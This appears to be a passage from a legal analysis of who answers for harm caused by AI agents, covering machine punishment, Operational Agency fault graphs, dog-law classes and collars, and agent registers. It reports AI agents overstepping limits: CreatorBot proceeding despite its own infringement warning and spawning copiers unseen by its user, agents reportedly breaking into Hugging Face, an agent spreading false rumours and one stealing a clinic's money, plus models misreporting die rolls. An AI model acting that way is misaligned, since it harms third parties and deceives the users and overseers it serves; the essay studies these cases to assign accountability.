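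All four models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. Warnings also helped. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls at the end of the user's instructions, but it is hard to write a ban in advance for every kind of dishonesty. An employee who receives a dishonest order can refuse it, report it to someone else or testify about it later, as Jeremiah Park did at Michael Coscia's trial. If he obeys, he can be liable too. A company that replaces him with a program loses someone who might have stopped the wrongdoing, and a prosecutor loses both a witness and a possible defendant.

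### Punishing the machine

If people can't find a suitable person to punish, they may want to punish the software. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Gabriel Lima and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, with 3,559 participants in total, on harm caused by automated systems. Participants wanted to punish the systems even though they didn't think the systems had minds. But they didn't expect the punishment to deter anyone or satisfy the wish for retribution, and they were unwilling to let the systems own the property they would need to pay a fine.

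A machine's appearance and behaviour can also affect how much people blame it. Danaher describes a 2006 experiment in which people held a delivery robot more responsible the more independently it acted, but less responsible if it explained what it was doing. In an earlier study, people assigned less responsibility to robots that looked less human. Danaher warns that manufacturers could exploit this by designing robots that draw blame away from the company.

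Punishing such a robot might not satisfy its victims, though. Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* found in a series of experiments that people punish machines for wrongdoing, but feel less strongly that justice has been done than when they punish a person. So a law that let prosecutors try the nurse's self-driving car could be popular when it passed and still disappoint her family after the verdict.

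## Proposals for tracing an agent's act back to people

If the nurse's family wanted to hold people responsible instead of a car, they could start with the manufacturer, whose name is on the bonnet. The right people are harder to find when one AI agent has launched 200 others, or when its user gave a false name. Some recent proposals would use an AI agent's design as evidence against those who built and ran it. Others would register agents in advance, so that anyone an agent harms can find out who is behind it.

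### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang propose a legal fiction that they call Operational Agency. A court would describe an AI system as if it had aims, foresight and standards of care, but would treat that description only as evidence of fault in the people who designed, deployed and used the system. The AI system would never become a defendant. They call this fiction "permeable" and contrast it with corporate personhood, an "opaque" fiction that can shield the people behind a company.

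The system's goal-directedness, meaning what its makers programmed or rewarded it to achieve, stands in for intent. Its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safety design shows whether they took reasonable care. Mukherjee and Chang would judge that care by a formula from a 1947 American case, under which a developer is careless to leave out a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a $20,000 approval screen would remove a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $100,000, so the developer should have built the screen.

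Mukherjee and Chang draw a graph in which people, companies and AI agents are points, and arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label, such as "control prompt", and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. They apply the graph to their example of a user who wanted a report on market trends. Her AI agent, CreatorBot, launched other agents, called ScraperBots, which copied protected material.

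In the hypothetical example, the arrow from the developer to CreatorBot is heavy. The company's documents show that it rewarded CreatorBot for acquiring data quickly and gave legal compliance a lower priority. Its own testers had reported that the system found illegal copying to be the most efficient method. CreatorBot's log contains a warning that infringement was highly probable, followed by a note that it was proceeding anyway. The only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, although the developer could have built a filter that recognises copyright notices. CreatorBot could also launch ScraperBots without telling the user.

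The user's arrow is light because she asked an innocent question and could not see the ScraperBots. It would be heavy if she had told CreatorBot to get around the access restrictions on a competitor's research portal. Even then, the developer might share liability for building a tool that was so easy to misuse. The arrow from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots shows that the copying resulted from the design, not from chance, and assigns no fault to either bot.

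The method can also include a separate deployer, which this example lacks. Suppose a consulting firm rents CreatorBot for its clients and, to save time, switches off a setting that requires human approval for each new agent. The firm's arrow becomes heavy and the developer's becomes lighter, because the developer supplied the safeguard. If CreatorBot had no such setting, the firm's arrow would be light unless its staff saw the warnings in the log.

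The weights don't determine how much each party should pay. If a court had to divide a $200,000 loss between the firm and the developer, "heavy" and "moderate" could mean 60 and 40 per cent or 80 and 20, so the firm could owe $120,000 or $160,000. Mukherjee and Chang leave the weighing to judges and juries, who already do it without a graph. The graph is probably most useful as a checklist of which documents to demand from whom.

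#### Whether design shows what people intended

Courts have never been able to observe a defendant's intent directly. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has always been a practical tool, which courts infer, impute and sometimes invent. Michael Coscia's conviction for spoofing supports using software's design as evidence of intent, because the jury could infer his intention from the cancellation rules in his program. That support is limited, though, because Coscia had asked for a decoy and a programmer had written those rules.

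In a trained system, people write the reward and training produces the tactics. Mukherjee and Chang call goal-directedness the "encoded, operational will of its human creators". That fairly describes a reward that engineers chose, but it can't describe misaligned behaviour, which by definition departs from what they wanted. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve hacking exercises, so the goal it gave them isn't evidence that it wanted them to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's lawyers would still use the early warnings and the missing monitoring, though these are evidence of carelessness rather than intent.

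The predictions are useful evidence but have a similar limit, because CreatorBot's log proves that the software produced a warning, not that anyone read it. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as knowing what its own system had flagged. This rule is reasonable in a negligence claim against a company that never looks at its logs. Knight Capital, for example, ignored 97 emails on the morning of its trading disaster. The rule isn't enough for a crime that requires actual knowledge. It could also tempt developers to build systems that record fewer warnings, unless courts treat missing records as a fault in the safety design.

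They go further and suggest that a developer who trains a system on documents about a risk cannot plead ignorance of it. But developers train language models on much of the internet, which describes almost every harm, so a judge who applied this rule literally would find almost any harm foreseeable.

Hindsight is also a risk. Mukherjee and Chang apply their method to the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and they have good evidence about its design. The software misread the crash as a sideways collision and pulled over, reaching 7 miles an hour with the woman underneath, whereas Waymo and Mobileye had published designs that bring the car to a safe stop. But Mukherjee and Chang also count Cruise's recall of 950 cars as proof of what the company should have known. Cruise filed that recall after the accident, so it is poor evidence of what the company knew that night.

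### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Operational Agency works only if its arrows start with a person. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard are more concerned with AI agents that seem to have nobody behind them. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by their "domesticity", roughly whether an accountable owner exists. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains that the three took the idea from medieval English law on dogs and wild animals.

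The scheme sorts systems into four classes by how dangerous they are and whether they have a clear owner. A low-risk system with a clear owner is a Pomeranian. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock gives Air Canada's chatbot as an example. A dangerous system with a clear owner, such as software that helps to prioritise emergency patients, is a pit bull and needs closer regulation. A low-risk system with no owner is a fox. Weinstock's example is an AI agent that offered code to a software project and spread false rumours about the person who rejected it. A dangerous system with no owner, such as an AI agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, is a wolf.

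Owners answer for Pomeranians and pit bulls. Medieval people tolerated foxes and killed wolves.

Deciding which agents count as ownerless is difficult. Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI had launched the agents and later admitted they were its own, so they were escaped pit bulls. *AI dog collars* (Fung, 2026) makes a similar objection, that developers wrote these agents and can restrain them if they choose. The confusion arises because Weinstock uses "domesticity" both for a system's tie to a responsible party and for how far anyone can control it. If an agent became a wolf whenever its company lost control of it, a company could escape liability by controlling its agents badly.

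*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting England's Animals Act 1971 to AI agents. Under the Act, a person who loses an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. Keepers of dangerous species are strictly liable, while for other animals the victim must generally show that the keeper knew of the dangerous trait. That may be hard to show for an AI agent, which, as the paper notes, may never have misbehaved before. A legislature could avoid this problem by treating agents with certain abilities as a dangerous species, for instance any agent that can spend money or run programs on other people's computers.

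#### The collar

For agents with owners, the group proposes a digital collar, a standard label that identifies the owner and states what the agent can do and is allowed to do. A bank's website could refuse agents without a collar, and a shop's could let them browse but not buy. Fung asks what use the collar is once the harm has happened, and whether the owner would be liable. The collar would give the victim the owner's name, but the hospital whose records an AI agent copied already had the company's name and still recovered nothing.

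The group models its scheme on the Charter of the Forest of 1217, which put less emphasis on names. The charter required people in the royal forests to have three claws cut from each dog's forefoot so that it could not chase deer, and fined an owner three shillings if inspectors found a dog with its claws uncut. The nearest modern equivalent is a limit on an AI agent's permissions, with a penalty for ignoring the limit even if no harm results.

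#### When there is no owner to find

Some AI agents might have no owner. Weinstock describes agents that people set running and forgot, which he compares to stray dogs. He also imagines thousands of layers of agents reporting to one another until nobody can connect cause and effect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) imagines an agent that raises money to pay for its own servers and outlives the person who made it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls such agents feral and borrows from animal law a ban on abandoning them and a rule that whoever captures one becomes its owner. A capture rule would at least provide someone to sue, though few people would want to capture an agent that came with a large debt.

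Seán Boddy and colleagues would let an ownerless agent become a kind of corporation (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest*, 2026). It would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. They think ownerless agents might choose to do this if websites shut out those that didn't.

Incorporating an AI agent partly answers an objection by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), that an agent has no money to lose and no body to lock up. An incorporated agent would have money, though its victims' claims could exhaust it. But Shruti Rajagopalan points out, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. An ownerless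 agent has no such officeholder. If a legislature required it to appoint one, it would no longer be ownerless, and the collar would be enough.

### Identifiers and registers

An identifier has to belong to the right AI agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from the question "Which AI did it?", which is hard to answer because AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. In *How to Count AIs*, they distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's actions to a human being, from "thick" identification, which picks out a lasting AI entity with coherent goals of its own.

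Thin identification is enough for compensation. The hinge supplier needs the workshop's name, but doesn't need to know whether the same copy of the program placed last week's order. Thick identification matters more if the law is meant to influence the AI itself, as these three scholars intend. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Because the company would own the resources its AIs need, they expect those AIs to share control only with others that have the same goals, and to respond to the threat of liability. A hospital seeking $300,000 in compensation doesn't need this prediction about AI behavior to be true.

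In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a registration framework for AI agents. He says that to work, the law needs ways to identify responsible actors, trace causes and establish authority, as well as available funds where money or serious risks are involved. An identifier supplies only the first of these. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer asks whether big platforms or open protocols will control the identifiers. If each platform sets its own rules, a user may need separate permission for her agent at every shop, and a shop can refuse, as Amazon did when it told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. One portable identity is more convenient, but it also lets shops share information about her more easily.

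### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Computers already exchange credentials that show whether a program may connect. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that these credentials don't establish who is legally responsible for the program or whether that person gave it authority. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, would record the answers at the moment of each act. They list six questions:

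| Legal question about the act | Record meant to answer it |
|---|---|
| For which legal person is the agent acting? | An entry in an independent register, tied to an identified person |
| Did that person have authority for this act, and did it pass to this agent? | A mandate setting the agent's limits, and a credential that carries them |
| Did that person have the legal capacity to act? | A note of the capacity in which the person registered, for example as a trustee |
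| What rights and obligations follow? | Contracts that pair ordinary language with code |
| Can anyone enforce them, and how? | The result of an automatic check before the act, with signed records from both sides |
| Who is liable for a loss, and for how much? | The log of the act, and any contract clause that divides losses |

If the workshop owner had registered her purchasing program with a mandate of 500 dollars per order, separate software would have compared its 40,000-dollar order for hinges with the mandate and either blocked it or sent it to her for approval before it reached the supplier. If that check had failed, the supplier's computer could still have read the limit in the program's credential. If it had accepted the order anyway, its signed record would help her prove that the supplier should have known something was wrong, as article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law requires.

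Each new agent gets its own entry, listed under the agent that created it, and can never have more authority than that agent. A publisher could therefore trace a ScraperBot to a registered company even after the bot had ceased to exist. Preventing the copying is harder because, although software can easily compare 40,000 with 500, deciding whether an article is free to copy takes judgement. Blycha and colleagues would give such questions to a "semantic" evaluator, which could also make mistakes.

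Registration provides a name in advance, as does the British rule that a company must accept responsibility before a car may drive itself. The log is also the kind of audit trail that the FTC's chairman wants investigators to rely on. But a clause dividing losses binds only those who agreed to it. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI about escaped agents, so even with a perfect log it would still have to prove a claim under ordinary law.

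Sometimes a public authority can bring a different claim. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by knowingly testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Its case rests partly on public nuisance, and establishing who owned the agents is not the main difficulty.

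Nobody yet knows how well the architecture works. Simulations comparing it with existing controls were still running when the paper came out. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture becomes better at reducing harm as more participants register, so the first companies to join would pay for a system that few of their trading partners could use.

### An anonymous user and a missing $90,000

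Suppose a man rents a server under a false name and pays in cryptocurrency. He installs an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download, alter and run. He strips out its safety training and tells the agent to earn as much as it can by trading online. The agent finds a dental clinic's banking password in a leaked file and moves $90,000 to a wallet it controls. The man did not tell it to steal, and the clinic knows only that its money is gone.

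**Operational Agency** would produce a graph with a heavy arrow from an unidentified man. The developer's arrow would probably be light, because its safeguards worked until the man removed them. He can also delete any logs on his server. The clinic's one advantage is that its experts can download the same model and test it. If they can remove the safety training in ten minutes, the clinic could argue that publishing the model was careless. Farrar suggests that extreme carelessness might be enough for liability. The developer would reply that people can alter any open-weight model, and that most people use such models honestly.

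The Harvard scheme would probably class the agent as a "wolf", although it has an owner. The owner won't buy it a "collar", and the agent gains nothing by incorporating while it can log in as the clinic's bookkeeper. A bank can turn away agents without collars only if it can tell that it is dealing with an agent.

**The Autonomy Under Law Architecture** has the same weakness. Blycha and colleagues concede that an unregistered copy of an open-weight model is governed only where registered parties refuse to deal with it. But their system could still protect the clinic by letting its bank require two separate approvals for any payment above $5,000, one from the clinic's registered program and one from its owner. The stolen password would then be useless for a $90,000 transfer, whoever was using it. Blycha and colleagues compare the two approvals to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state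 of Qin, whose two halves had to match before a commander could normally mobilise 50 or more soldiers.

Ordinary detective work might do more to find the man who ran the agent. A court can already order the server company to hand over its records, and a cryptocurrency exchange may have his real name if he ever converted the money to dollars. A law requiring server companies to check their customers' identities would help in this case, but not if he had run the agent on his own computer.

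#### New law or better evidence

Lawyers could use Operational Agency now, because it only organises documentary and expert evidence that courts already accept. Website operators can require collars in their terms of service, and two companies can adopt the architecture's mandates and checks by contract. Legislation would be needed to make registration compulsory, let ownerless agents incorporate, or make keepers strictly liable for agents that escape.

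None of the identification schemes creates a legal claim that doesn't already exist. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. If Congress wanted the clinic to be able to recover damages from the developer of the open-weight model, it would have to pass a law allowing that, and some developers might then stop publishing their models.

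#### The cost to honest users

Operational Agency places no burden on honest users until there is a lawsuit. Then their instructions become evidence, including anything private they told the agent. For claims as small as the clinic's or the Tennessee nurse's, the experts could also cost more than the loss.

Under a registration system, everyone pays before any harm occurs. If a million small businesses each paid $100 a year for registration and checks, the system would have to prevent more than 1,100 thefts of $90,000 every year to pay for itself. Compulsory insurance would be hardest on hobbyists and students, whose agents may do very little but whose risks an insurer can't easily judge.

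The effect on privacy depends on who can see whose agent it is. A journalist might send an AI agent to collect a company's public filings, and if the agent carried her name, it would alert the company. The public register in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture works more like a number plate. It leaves out names, but the registrar knows who is behind each entry. A stranger who looked up the agent's number would not find the journalist's name, though the company could still recognise the agent on every visit if it kept the same number. The operator that stores the agent's mandates and activity records would also know a good deal about her work. Blycha and colleagues want such operators to owe duties of confidentiality that no contract can remove. Those duties would not stop a hacker or a court that ordered the operator to hand over the records.
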